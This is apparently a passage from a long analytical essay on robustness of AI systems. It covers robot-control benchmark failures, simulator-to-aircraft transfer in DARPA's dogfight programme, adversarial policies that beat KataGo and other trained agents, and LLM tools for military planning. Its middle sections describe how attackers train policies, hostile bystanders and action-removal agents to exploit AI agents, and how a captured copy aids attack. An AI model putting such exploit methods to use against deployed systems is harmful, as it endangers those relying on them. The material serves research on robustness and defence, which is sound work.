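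Many researchers test robot control models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where good models succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with differences in starting position too small to see. A model could therefore score well by memorizing the training tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 10,030 altered tasks by changing seven things one at a time. The table includes two of the models they tested, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and its first row gives success rates on the unaltered tasks. The last two columns show MCF-Proto, a model described in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and a model from *Leap-VLA* (2026) that was trained only on the original tasks.

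| Success rate (%) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | Leap-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 94.2 | 97.1 | – | – |
| Camera moved | 13.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 | 77.2 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 70.2 |
| Lighting changed | 85.0 | 88.7 | 98.3 | 53.5 |
| Background changed | 81.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| Noisy images | 79.0 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
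| Objects added or moved | 68.9 | 74.2 | 82.1 | 67.7 |

Changes in geometry reduced the 2025 models' performance the most. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers a plausible explanation. A new background leaves the correct movement unchanged, but a new camera position or starting pose changes how what the robot sees relates to how it should move. MCF-Proto therefore expresses movements relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. Leap-VLA has almost the opposite pattern of strengths, so claims of robustness need to specify the type of change.

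Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but some of this apparent robustness came from ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to fetch soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup.

Zhou and colleagues also found that robot models repeated familiar movements when the scene or instruction changed. When they removed the salad dressing from the table, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the dressing. Models that had scored above 90% failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task was changed slightly. On one group of tasks with changed positions, the strongest model, π0.5,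 succeeded 38% of the time, while π0 and the older OpenVLA never succeeded.

Two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair of changes and found lower success rates than they would have expected if the effects were independent. A vehicle that has been driven hard for a week may well have a loose camera and a dirty lens at the same time, so results from testing one change at a time probably make it look more dependable than it is.

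### What the newer scores measure

By late 2026, models performed much better under these changed conditions. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) gives overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, including 96.2% when the arm starts in a new pose, a condition in which π0 had scored 6.0%.

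That 87.8% is hard to reconcile with ΔWAM's other scores, which include 60.9% for camera changes and 58.4% for object layout. *DIVA* (2026) lists how many altered tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. With that mix, even a perfect score on noisy images would bring ΔWAM's total to only about 83%, so the reported total may be based on a different mix. Camera changes also hurt the model described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which loses less than two points to changes in lighting, background or noise, but falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves.

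Moved objects and changed tasks are still difficult for many models. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, the system in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93.0% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 18.1% with objects in new positions and 21.5% with changed tasks. Leap-VLA succeeded 9.5% of the time with objects in new positions and 20.4% with changed tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) corrected the LIBERO-PRO evaluation and found the same pattern of failure in two model families, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7.

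*Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) reports one of the larger improvements, which came from giving the part of the model that produces movements a task-relevant point in three-dimensional space. This raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 47.0% to 72.2%, and with changed tasks from 37.3% to 75.9%. Both versions had the same training data, so the gain seems to come from the point. Because the point specifies where the arm should reach, the model can rely less on positions learned in training.

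*RageVLA* (2026) reports the highest success rate with moved objects, between 94% and 96.5%, but on only one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and after training on deliberately altered data. Its designers also had to mark some test episodes as infeasible, such as those where the object starts out of the arm's reach, and failing these should not count against a model.

Training on varied data is the same method as domain randomization, and it works for the properties that the trainers vary. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of varied scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a new starting pose, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

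LIBERO-Plus prohibits training on its altered tasks, but designers can still read the list of changes. VLANeXt's designers tried many combinations of components and kept the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus. This is sensible engineering, but it means the 83.9% success rate measures tolerance for seven changes the designers knew about. SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to keep designers from having that knowledge. The LIBERO-Plus tests also run in a simulator, so they don't measure the gap between simulation and reality, and a success rate doesn't show when a robot moves less well but still completes the task.

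### A dogfight with perfect information

Air combat is the best-known military case of moving a learned policy from a simulator to a real vehicle. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, which Lockheed Martin built. The program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none.

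The program had three separately trained policies. One tried to get behind the opponent, and the other two attacked from any direction, one more cautiously than the other. A fourth policy chose among them ten times a second. To do damage, an aircraft had to keep its nose pointed almost exactly at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away.

The simulator gave each program the opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn and remaining health, with no sensor error. A pilot in a real fight has to find the other aircraft, keep it in sight and judge what it is doing. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence of skill at manoeuvring with perfect information, but little evidence of skill at fighting without it.

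The Lockheed team found that even a change of computer hardware could alter the outcome of a simulated fight. Given the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At fifty actions per simulated second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss or a loss into a win, though this doesn't show that the program was worse on the other hardware. The team responded by training its policies on rounded numbers.

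Pope and colleagues listed what the simulator still needed before the program could fly real aircraft, including domain randomization, incomplete and estimated information, and models of other aircraft. An aircraft with slightly more drag than its model is like a robot with a heavier load, and random variation in training or a quick estimate of the drag in flight should handle much of the difference. An opponent that disappears behind a cloud is a harder problem, because the policy loses an input it always had in training and needs some way to estimate where the other aircraft has gone.

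### From the simulator to the aircraft

In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Defence Connect reported that the aircraft flew several times over several days. By September 2023 it was flying dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

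The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The count doesn't separate corrections to the simulated physics from safety features or ordinary bug fixes, so it only loosely indicates how much the simulator differed from live flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said flying the programs was critical to checking that difference. With a safety trip system on board, the team could update a program from flight data and fly it again within hours.

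BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, an unofficial account, describes the same routine in later tests on the X-62A. After each flight, engineers replayed the recorded data in the simulator, compared predicted and actual behaviour, and corrected the software.

A few hours is very quick for changing a fighter aircraft's software. But like HYDRA's repairs between battles, these corrections help only on later flights, and the engineers can't make them unless the aircraft returns with its data.

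## What changes when an opponent chooses the conditions?

When an opponent chooses the conditions, good average performance is little evidence that a system will work, because the opponent will keep creating whatever situation the system handles worst. A robot that falls on one patch of ground in a thousand usually walks well, but it is useless if an enemy can find that patch and lure the robot onto it every time.

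So far, chance has decided whether the convoy's bridge is standing. Now suppose a raider decides instead. Each day, the raider has only enough men to either destroy the bridge or wait in ambush on the long road.

| Travel time | Raider drops the bridge | Raider ambushes the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy tries the bridge | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Convoy takes the long road | 5 hours | 8 hours |

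This is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose the raider has dropped the bridge on 40% of days. Trips that try the bridge would then average 4 hours, and a staff judging by the record would try it every day. Once the raider noticed, he would drop the bridge every day and the trips would take 7 hours. Always taking the long road is worse, because he would ambush it every day and the trips would take 8 hours. A staff that plans for the worst case but sticks to one road therefore can't guarantee a trip shorter than 7 hours.

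The convoy can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses at random with set probabilities. If it tries the bridge with probability p, its average time is

7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p hours if the raider drops the bridge

2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p hours if he ambushes the long road

These are equal when p is 0.375, and both are then 5.75 hours. Even if the raider knows p, he cannot push the average any higher. But if a spy tells him which road the convoy has picked before he commits his men, the convoy is back to 7 hours at best. The guarantee covers only the average, so any single trip may still take 8 hours.

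*Exploitability* measures how much worse a strategy does than perfect play when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. Always trying the bridge takes 7 hours at worst, compared with 5.75 for perfect play, so its exploitability is 1.25 hours. Always taking the long road has an exploitability of 2.25 hours. Tossing a fair coin takes 6 hours at worst, so its exploitability is only 15 minutes, although it takes longer on average than always trying the bridge against the raider who destroys the bridge on 40% of days.

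Researchers can't calculate the best opponent in a large game, so they train an *adversarial policy* to beat one particular agent by finding its weaknesses, then measure how much it wins. That amount is a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. If the policy fails to win, the agent may be sound, or the training may have been too short to find its weaknesses.

### Practising against oneself

Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. It produced the strongest programs for Go and chess, and it seems to prepare an agent for opponents automatically, since each improvement gives the agent a stronger opponent.

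Self-play training can also repeat the same strategies without end. Suppose a program plays both sides of the convoy game, and each side learns only to beat the other's latest version. The convoy tries the bridge, so the raider learns to destroy it. The convoy switches to the long road, the raider learns to ambush it there, and the convoy goes back to the bridge. Each new version beats the opponent's last one, but after a thousand rounds the convoy still has a strategy that loses to an obvious reply.

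Keeping the old opponents fixes this. Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, keeps a growing population of policies for each side. It plays them against each other, finds the best mixture for each side, trains a new policy to beat the other side's mixture, and adds it to the population. In the convoy game, the populations soon contain both roads and both raids. The best mixture is then to try the bridge with probability 0.375. The process stops there because no new policy can beat that mixture.

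AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of agents based on a similar idea. Some of these agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, even if they played poorly otherwise. This should expose more weaknesses than playing against copies of itself, because an agent that never makes a strange move would never learn to answer it.

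Training can vary the setting as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that trains an agent against a population of opponents and stores the settings in which the agent does badly against each one. It tracks them together because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest setting on average may not make the hardest combination. A second method, MADRID, tests agents after training. It divides a simulated football pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball, then searches each for situations in which a trained agent does much worse than another policy would. One of the weaknesses it found in a strong football agent involved the offside rule.

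A population of opponents covers only the weaknesses that at least one member has found. Full coverage is possible in the convoy example, which has only two possible raids, but not in Go, where nobody can list every way to play.

### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program trained by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. It becomes stronger than the best humans at about 64 visits.

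In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They had "gray-box" access, meaning they could see the output of KataGo's network for any position but not its internal workings. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits.

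The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround it, and then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps predicting a win until the ring is captured. A human amateur can defend almost every time by capturing the small group inside first.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of the training games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant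 parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

The first two defences worked well against attacks they had trained on. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. After nine rounds, the second defence beat every earlier attacker when it had a modest amount of search. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train each attacker as a share of that used to train its victim.

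| Defence | Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
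| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the vision transformer took little computing power to train and the figure includes the computing power used to develop the original attack. Adapting that attack took less computing power than training the transformer.

Nearly all the successful attacks were rings of a slightly different size or shape. The differences are trivial to a person, but the programs had apparently learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocked the recapture.

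The second defence is relevant to population training because its training data still included games against all the earlier attackers. This kept it from returning to old weaknesses as it fixed new ones, but it still lost to the next variation of the attack. It was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and with equal search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of its games against the defended version.

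The defences made attacks require more computation and win less often, and more search stopped some of them almost completely. But one attacker still won 42% of the time against a program using a thousand times the search it needs to beat people, and a success rate that high would be worrying in war.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it. An agent that trains only against its equal may never see a foolish plan that happens to work. They suggest population methods and DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play in the board game Stratego, as remedies, but they tested neither. They also note that producing attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow training against many more.

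A later defence mixes the two types of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that had transformer layers between the convolutional ones. Each network played 720 games from positions where a ring was already forming. The original attacker beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's May 2023 network had looked nearly safe in the same sort of test, but an adapted attacker later won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

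### Taking away options

An enemy can also remove the actions a system relies on. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker, mostly in small poker games, to choose when to delete one of a player's legal actions. The player keeps learning with the actions that remain.

In the largest game, the player lost an average of 0.09 per hand when nobody interfered, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when an attacker chose which to remove. The attacker did 4.8 times as much damage as random removal, compared with 2.2 times in a much smaller version. In the smaller game, Kujur also made random removal affect exactly as many situations as the attacker did. The attacker still did 2.24 times as much damage, so it wasn't simply removing actions in more places.

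The damage from removing an action at one point is roughly

chance of reaching that point × (value of the best action − value of the action left)

Suppose 90% of convoys use one junction, where a closure delays them by ten minutes, and 40% use another, where a closure delays them by two hours. Averaged over all convoys, closing the first adds 9 minutes and closing the second adds 48. An enemy who has studied the traffic will close the second, while a test that closes junctions at random will often cause no serious delay.

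Kujur found the same pattern in a chase on a small grid. The agent being chased scored 0.70 normally, 0.04 when moves were removed at random, and −0.58 when an attacker chose the removals. Permanently removing its ability to move up made no difference, because the agent took another route. A system can often work around a constant loss but would struggle if the same loss came only at the worst moments.

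Further training did not restore the players' results. Some of that loss is inevitable, because training cannot bring back a removed option, such as a bridge that a convoy needs to cross. The attacker also had unusual power over the game, although it still beat random removal when it could see only public information and not the player's private card. These games are also tiny compared with a military operation.

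### Bystanders and partners

Units that take no part in a task can still make an AI system fail at it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral units to disrupt AI agents in StarCraft II battles and simulated traffic. The neutral units moved around in the same space as these victims and were rewarded when the victims were harmed or delayed. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two teams of eight marines, and from 96% to zero in a larger mixed battle. In a motorway test, their success rate fell from 100% to 12%.

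Retraining the victims against the bystanders raised their win rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. An enemy who never attacked again would therefore still have done lasting harm. Another defence, PATROL, kept the win rate at 82% in a one-against-one battle, but the rate fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed their number.

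The convoy's designers would probably have modelled the raider and treated the other traffic as harmless. The raider could exploit that assumption by having a few lorries parked at the right bend. Screening out every civilian vehicle isn't realistic, since nearly all of them are harmless.

Adversarial training can fail when the adversary plays a teammate. Suppose a convoy trains with an escort that is rewarded whenever the convoy does badly. The escort will stay at home, and the convoy will learn nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) requires the training partner to be rational, meaning that its behavior must be a best response to some possible teammate. An escort that waits at the north gate because it expects to meet the convoy there is still difficult to work with, but the convoy can learn to adapt to it.

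They used this to attack an agent trained by self-play in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the rational attacker. Its play depended on the two cooks always passing each other clockwise, and the attacker went the other way.

In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 with its usual partner but only 0.16 against one of the new attacks. An agent trained with one of the rational methods scored 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 under both attacks. An agent given ordinary adversarial training scored zero in every case because its partner had sabotaged every game.

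This method is useful for preparing to work with allies, such as in a force assembled in a hurry, where an escort from another unit may have sensible habits that the convoy has never encountered. In a zero-sum game, hurting the other side is already rational, so the main version of the method is identical to ordinary adversarial training and adds no further protection against a raider.

### Can a real enemy practise?

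An obvious objection is that no enemy gets to fight a system millions of times. The original Go attack took 545 million training steps. Peng and colleagues needed about two million simulated battles to train their bystanders on one map. They also didn't let the victims learn while the attackers trained, whereas a real army would notice that it kept losing and change something.

Attackers in Go also have a perfect simulator, because the rules fully define the game. An enemy practising against a copy of the convoy's software would have to simulate mud, radios and tired drivers, and his attack might transfer from simulation to the real world no better than a robot's policy does.

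The reply is weaker if the enemy has a copy of the system. A drone that comes down intact may still carry its policy, which the enemy can then test in a laboratory as often as they like. If the model is sold commercially or published openly, they don't need to capture one. Tseng and colleagues point out that anyone with a full copy of a Go program can win half their games against it, without any training, by using the copy to choose their moves.

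Updating the software makes a captured copy out of date, but an old attack is a good starting point for a new one. Tseng and colleagues estimate that adapting a 2023 attack to the May 2024 version of KataGo, a Go-playing program, took about 290 days of computing on one graphics processor. Training KataGo over the same year took about 15,600 processor-days.

Without a copy of the system, an enemy can practise on a similar one, but this works less well. The original attack won only about 3.5% of games against two other Go programs that it had never trained on, as Tony Wang acknowledged in an online comment. He argued that even this shows a real flaw, since those programs are stronger than any human and the attacking program loses to a weak amateur like himself. At that rate, a single raid would probably fail, but an enemy with cheap drones who could make twenty independent attempts would have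 about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

People can also learn the attack. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, started from the assumption that no human could copy it, but found that humans could. A human expert also reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs. Finding the idea took millions of games, but someone who understands it can explain it in a few sentences and adjust it to an opponent they have never queried.

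Repeated contact helps the enemy for the same reason. If a thousand vehicles run the same policy, what the enemy learns from one applies to all of them. A few hundred encounters are far too few to train a network from scratch, but they may be enough for a sergeant to notice that the trucks always stop for a cow. So the reply is a fair reason to doubt that an enemy could run a brute-force search during a war, but a poor reason to expect a widely used system's weaknesses to stay secret.

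### Learning from someone who lies

The mixed strategy protects the convoy from a clever raider, but it also averages 5.75 hours against a stupid one. Opponent modelling tries to do better by estimating what a particular opponent will do from his past actions. For example, the air-combat agent of Floyd and colleagues tried to recognise an enemy jet's behaviour and predict its next move.

The convoy should try the bridge whenever the raider's chance of dropping it is below 0.75. Suppose he has dropped it on four of the last ten days. If his true rate were 0.75, he would drop it on four or fewer days in ten only about 2% of the time, so the staff can be fairly confident that his past rate was lower. If he continues to drop it 40% of the time, trying the bridge takes an average of 4 hours per trip, 1.75 hours less than the mixed strategy.

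But the raider can watch how the convoy learns. Suppose the convoy always assumes he will repeat his last move. After an ambush on the long road, it tries the bridge, so he destroys the bridge and the trip takes 7 hours. The convoy then switches to the long road, where he ambushes it, and the trip takes 8 hours. It now averages 7.5 hours, which is worse than if it had learned nothing and tried the bridge every day.

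The longer the convoy's memory, the more the raider must give up to deceive it. Suppose he has to leave the bridge alone for nine trips to build up the convoy's trust. The convoy then crosses in 2 hours each time, when he could have held it to 5.75, so he gives up nearly 34 hours of delay in total. Dropping the bridge on the tenth trip gains him 1.25 hours. The deception is worthwhile only if the tenth trip matters at least 27 times as much as each of the others, which it may well do if the first nine carried blankets and the tenth carries the guns for an attack.

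An opponent can also deceive the sensors. The Bayesian planner from earlier switched to the long road after two reports of destroyed bridges nearby. A raider could use paint and rubble to make two sound bridges look destroyed, then wait on the long road. If the staff think there is an even chance that he has disguised any bridge still standing, the planner can include that in its calculation. Two such reports then raise the probability of the bad world from 0.4 to only 0.57, instead of 0.89, and the convoy keeps to the bridge. The planner would now need six reports to switch routes, so it would also react more slowly when the bridges really are down.

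Lauffer and colleagues show that one program can deliberately steer what another learns. During training, each agent has a "manipulator", which predicts how the agent's policy will change after its next few learning steps and acts to push that change in a chosen direction. The manipulators can calculate the effects of the agent's learning rule, which a raider usually could not do. Capturing a system that continued to learn in the field might give him much of that ability.

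Tseng and colleagues nevertheless list defences that update during play as a promising direction, because an attacker can take as long as he needs against a fixed victim. The convoy can get some of the benefit by using its model of the raider to adjust the odds of taking each road, rather than to choose the road outright. If it thinks he is neglecting the bridge, it could raise its chance of trying the bridge from 0.375 to 0.5. Against the raider who drops the bridge on 40% of days, this change saves an average of 21 minutes a trip, but if he has been faking, it adds an average of 15 minutes.

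## Do AI tools for military staffs adapt plans, or only produce them faster?

So far, AI tools for military staffs have mostly produced plans faster. If a raider attacking a convoy changes his habits, the convoy's staff can now have software draft a new plan in seconds. There is much less public evidence about whether the new plan would suit the changed situation, because in the published tests the plan usually stayed the same once issued.

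Many of these tools use large language models, which have a clear advantage over earlier planners in the range of changes they can handle. HYDRA could correct only the five parts of its model that its designers had made adjustable, whereas officers can give a language model any change they can put into words. For example, the model can plan around a bridge that won't hold loaded trucks, even though the program has no variable for bridge strength, but someone still has to find out about the problem and enter it.

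### From intent to orders

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning assistant built at the US Army Research Laboratory. The assistant uses a version of GPT-4 that was not retrained for the task. The program sends the model one long request containing the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every unit on both sides, and short extracts from military doctrine. The request also lists the two orders the model may give: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.

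The model returns one or more courses of action. Each has a name, a short explanation of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit. The program draws these orders as arrows on a map. An officer picks one course of action and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites it. The first drafts take seconds and a final plan takes a few minutes.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The score went up for each unit that crossed and each enemy destroyed, and down for retreats and losses. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, the best version's average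 score was 3.4% lower than a human expert's.

The feedback was the same two comments every time, and they contained much of the tactics. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was to leave the scout to hold one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The improvement therefore shows that the model can follow an officer's instructions, which is useful, but a person supplied the ideas.

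The test left little room for unforeseen events. The model had the starting position of every enemy unit, and those units defended fixed positions, apart from an aviation unit on a fixed patrol. Under COA-GPT's plans, each friendly unit followed its first order until the battle ended. The human expert could give new orders throughout and lost the fewest units. COA-GPT lost the most, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gave orders only at the start. If so, changing orders during the battle saved units even against an enemy that barely reacted.

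The COA-GPT paper also says that the system adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining and could update plans during missions. Both claims are plausible for a language model, but the test used only one map, and the paper lists other terrain and a more realistic enemy commander as future work.

COA-GPT was still experimental when the Army took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) explains that leaders at several levels of command could now express their intent by drawing on a shared map. This matters for mission command because a subordinate's tool must be given the purpose of a move to change the route sensibly. The article came out five days before the exercise ended and gives no results.

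### Ten options in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published more figures, from a series of experiments named the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold.

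Some of the options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. The mistake resembles the missing visibility limit at Desert One. As with the weak bridge, planning again with the same model would probably repeat the error.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the general, since people also make unworkable plans. The same account mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says that one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. A developer would have had to make that adjustment, so this is another case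 of people repairing the model.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be unusable, and an officer would need to know about sensors and weather to identify them.

Checking can use up much of the time that the software saves. Suppose news of a broken bridge takes 30 minutes to reach the staff. They then spend 16 minutes drafting three options, 9 minutes checking them and 20 minutes getting the new order to the convoy, for a total of 75 minutes. If software drafts the three options almost instantly, the total falls to 59 minutes, a saving of about a fifth. If it drafts ten and the staff check them all at the same rate, the total rises to 80 minutes. They could stop at the first workable option, but then the other nine add nothing. (These times are invented, apart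 from the 16 minutes.)

### 97% against 48%

DASH-3, in September 2025, used harder problems. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that software produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met that standard.

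Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The human participants came from the American, Canadian and British forces. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure.

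The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and tables of figures for missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the software didn't. The company behind the best system, though, had first reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative sections so that its program could use them. A wartime staff might not have time to do this for each new report.

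The 97% figure is also for the best of several systems, so an average tool would presumably have done worse. Neither account gives the number of plans. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, which also ran the experiment, but neither account names the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. Who the judges were and what they knew could have affected the result, because "viable" is a loose standard.

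Neither account describes a change that arrived after someone had issued a plan. One problem came close, since it required new destinations for aircraft whose home base had been damaged. This is a kind of replanning, but the damage was given in the problem, so nobody had to notice it. Weather could have been a better test. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley doesn't say whether any of these announcements disrupted a finished plan or how the tools responded. Because people had already decided the weather's effects, DASH-3 also can't show whether the tools had got better at matching sensors to weather, which was a problem in DASH-2.

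Ohlund argues that software can make plans adaptable by working out many routes for a bomber, each with its own supporting aircraft, and leaving most of them in reserve as the situation develops. These alternatives are branches, and writing hundreds of them with little effort would be a real gain. But they only cover changes that the software represents, and the tankers and escorts for the unused routes have to be available when the bomber needs them.

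Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The results also suggest that people might struggle to check the software's work. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said on a conference panel that when AI is used narrowly, officers still have a fairly good intuition for what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In an unforeseen situation, that intuition is weaker. The people in DASH-3 produced workable plans less than half the time, and a headquarters facing the same problems would rely on people like them to catch the software's mistakes. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the experiment didn't test this.

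### The 36% claim

Thunderforge is a US military programme that helps the Pacific and European commands plan using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on a defence news site, Scale AI, which sells the software, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

The figure may come from a study. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short item that relays a Breaking Defense piece and describes Scale AI's e-book, credits it to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". It adds that planning teams using the software produced work at least as good as the control groups' work. It doesn't name the organisation, and no published study has turned up that would let anyone check the number of teams, the tasks or the grading.

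The advertisement also applies the 36% figure to planning time as a whole, while the relayed item says that teams finished *mission analysis* 36% faster. Mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, is only the first part of planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) lists developing, analysing and choosing courses of action as the other three. If mission analysis takes a quarter of planning time, finishing it 36% sooner shortens the whole process by 9%.

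Neither version concerns changes to a plan under way, though Scale AI has ambitions to support them. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes, after agents have run thousands of simulations overnight. The post presents this as something the agents "will be designed" to do. It also compares such systems to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. This overstates what planning software does, because writing a plan does not carry it out. A staff that writes three plans in the time it used to take to write one still has only one convoy, and the trucks take as long as before to turn round.

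### When the enemy gets a turn

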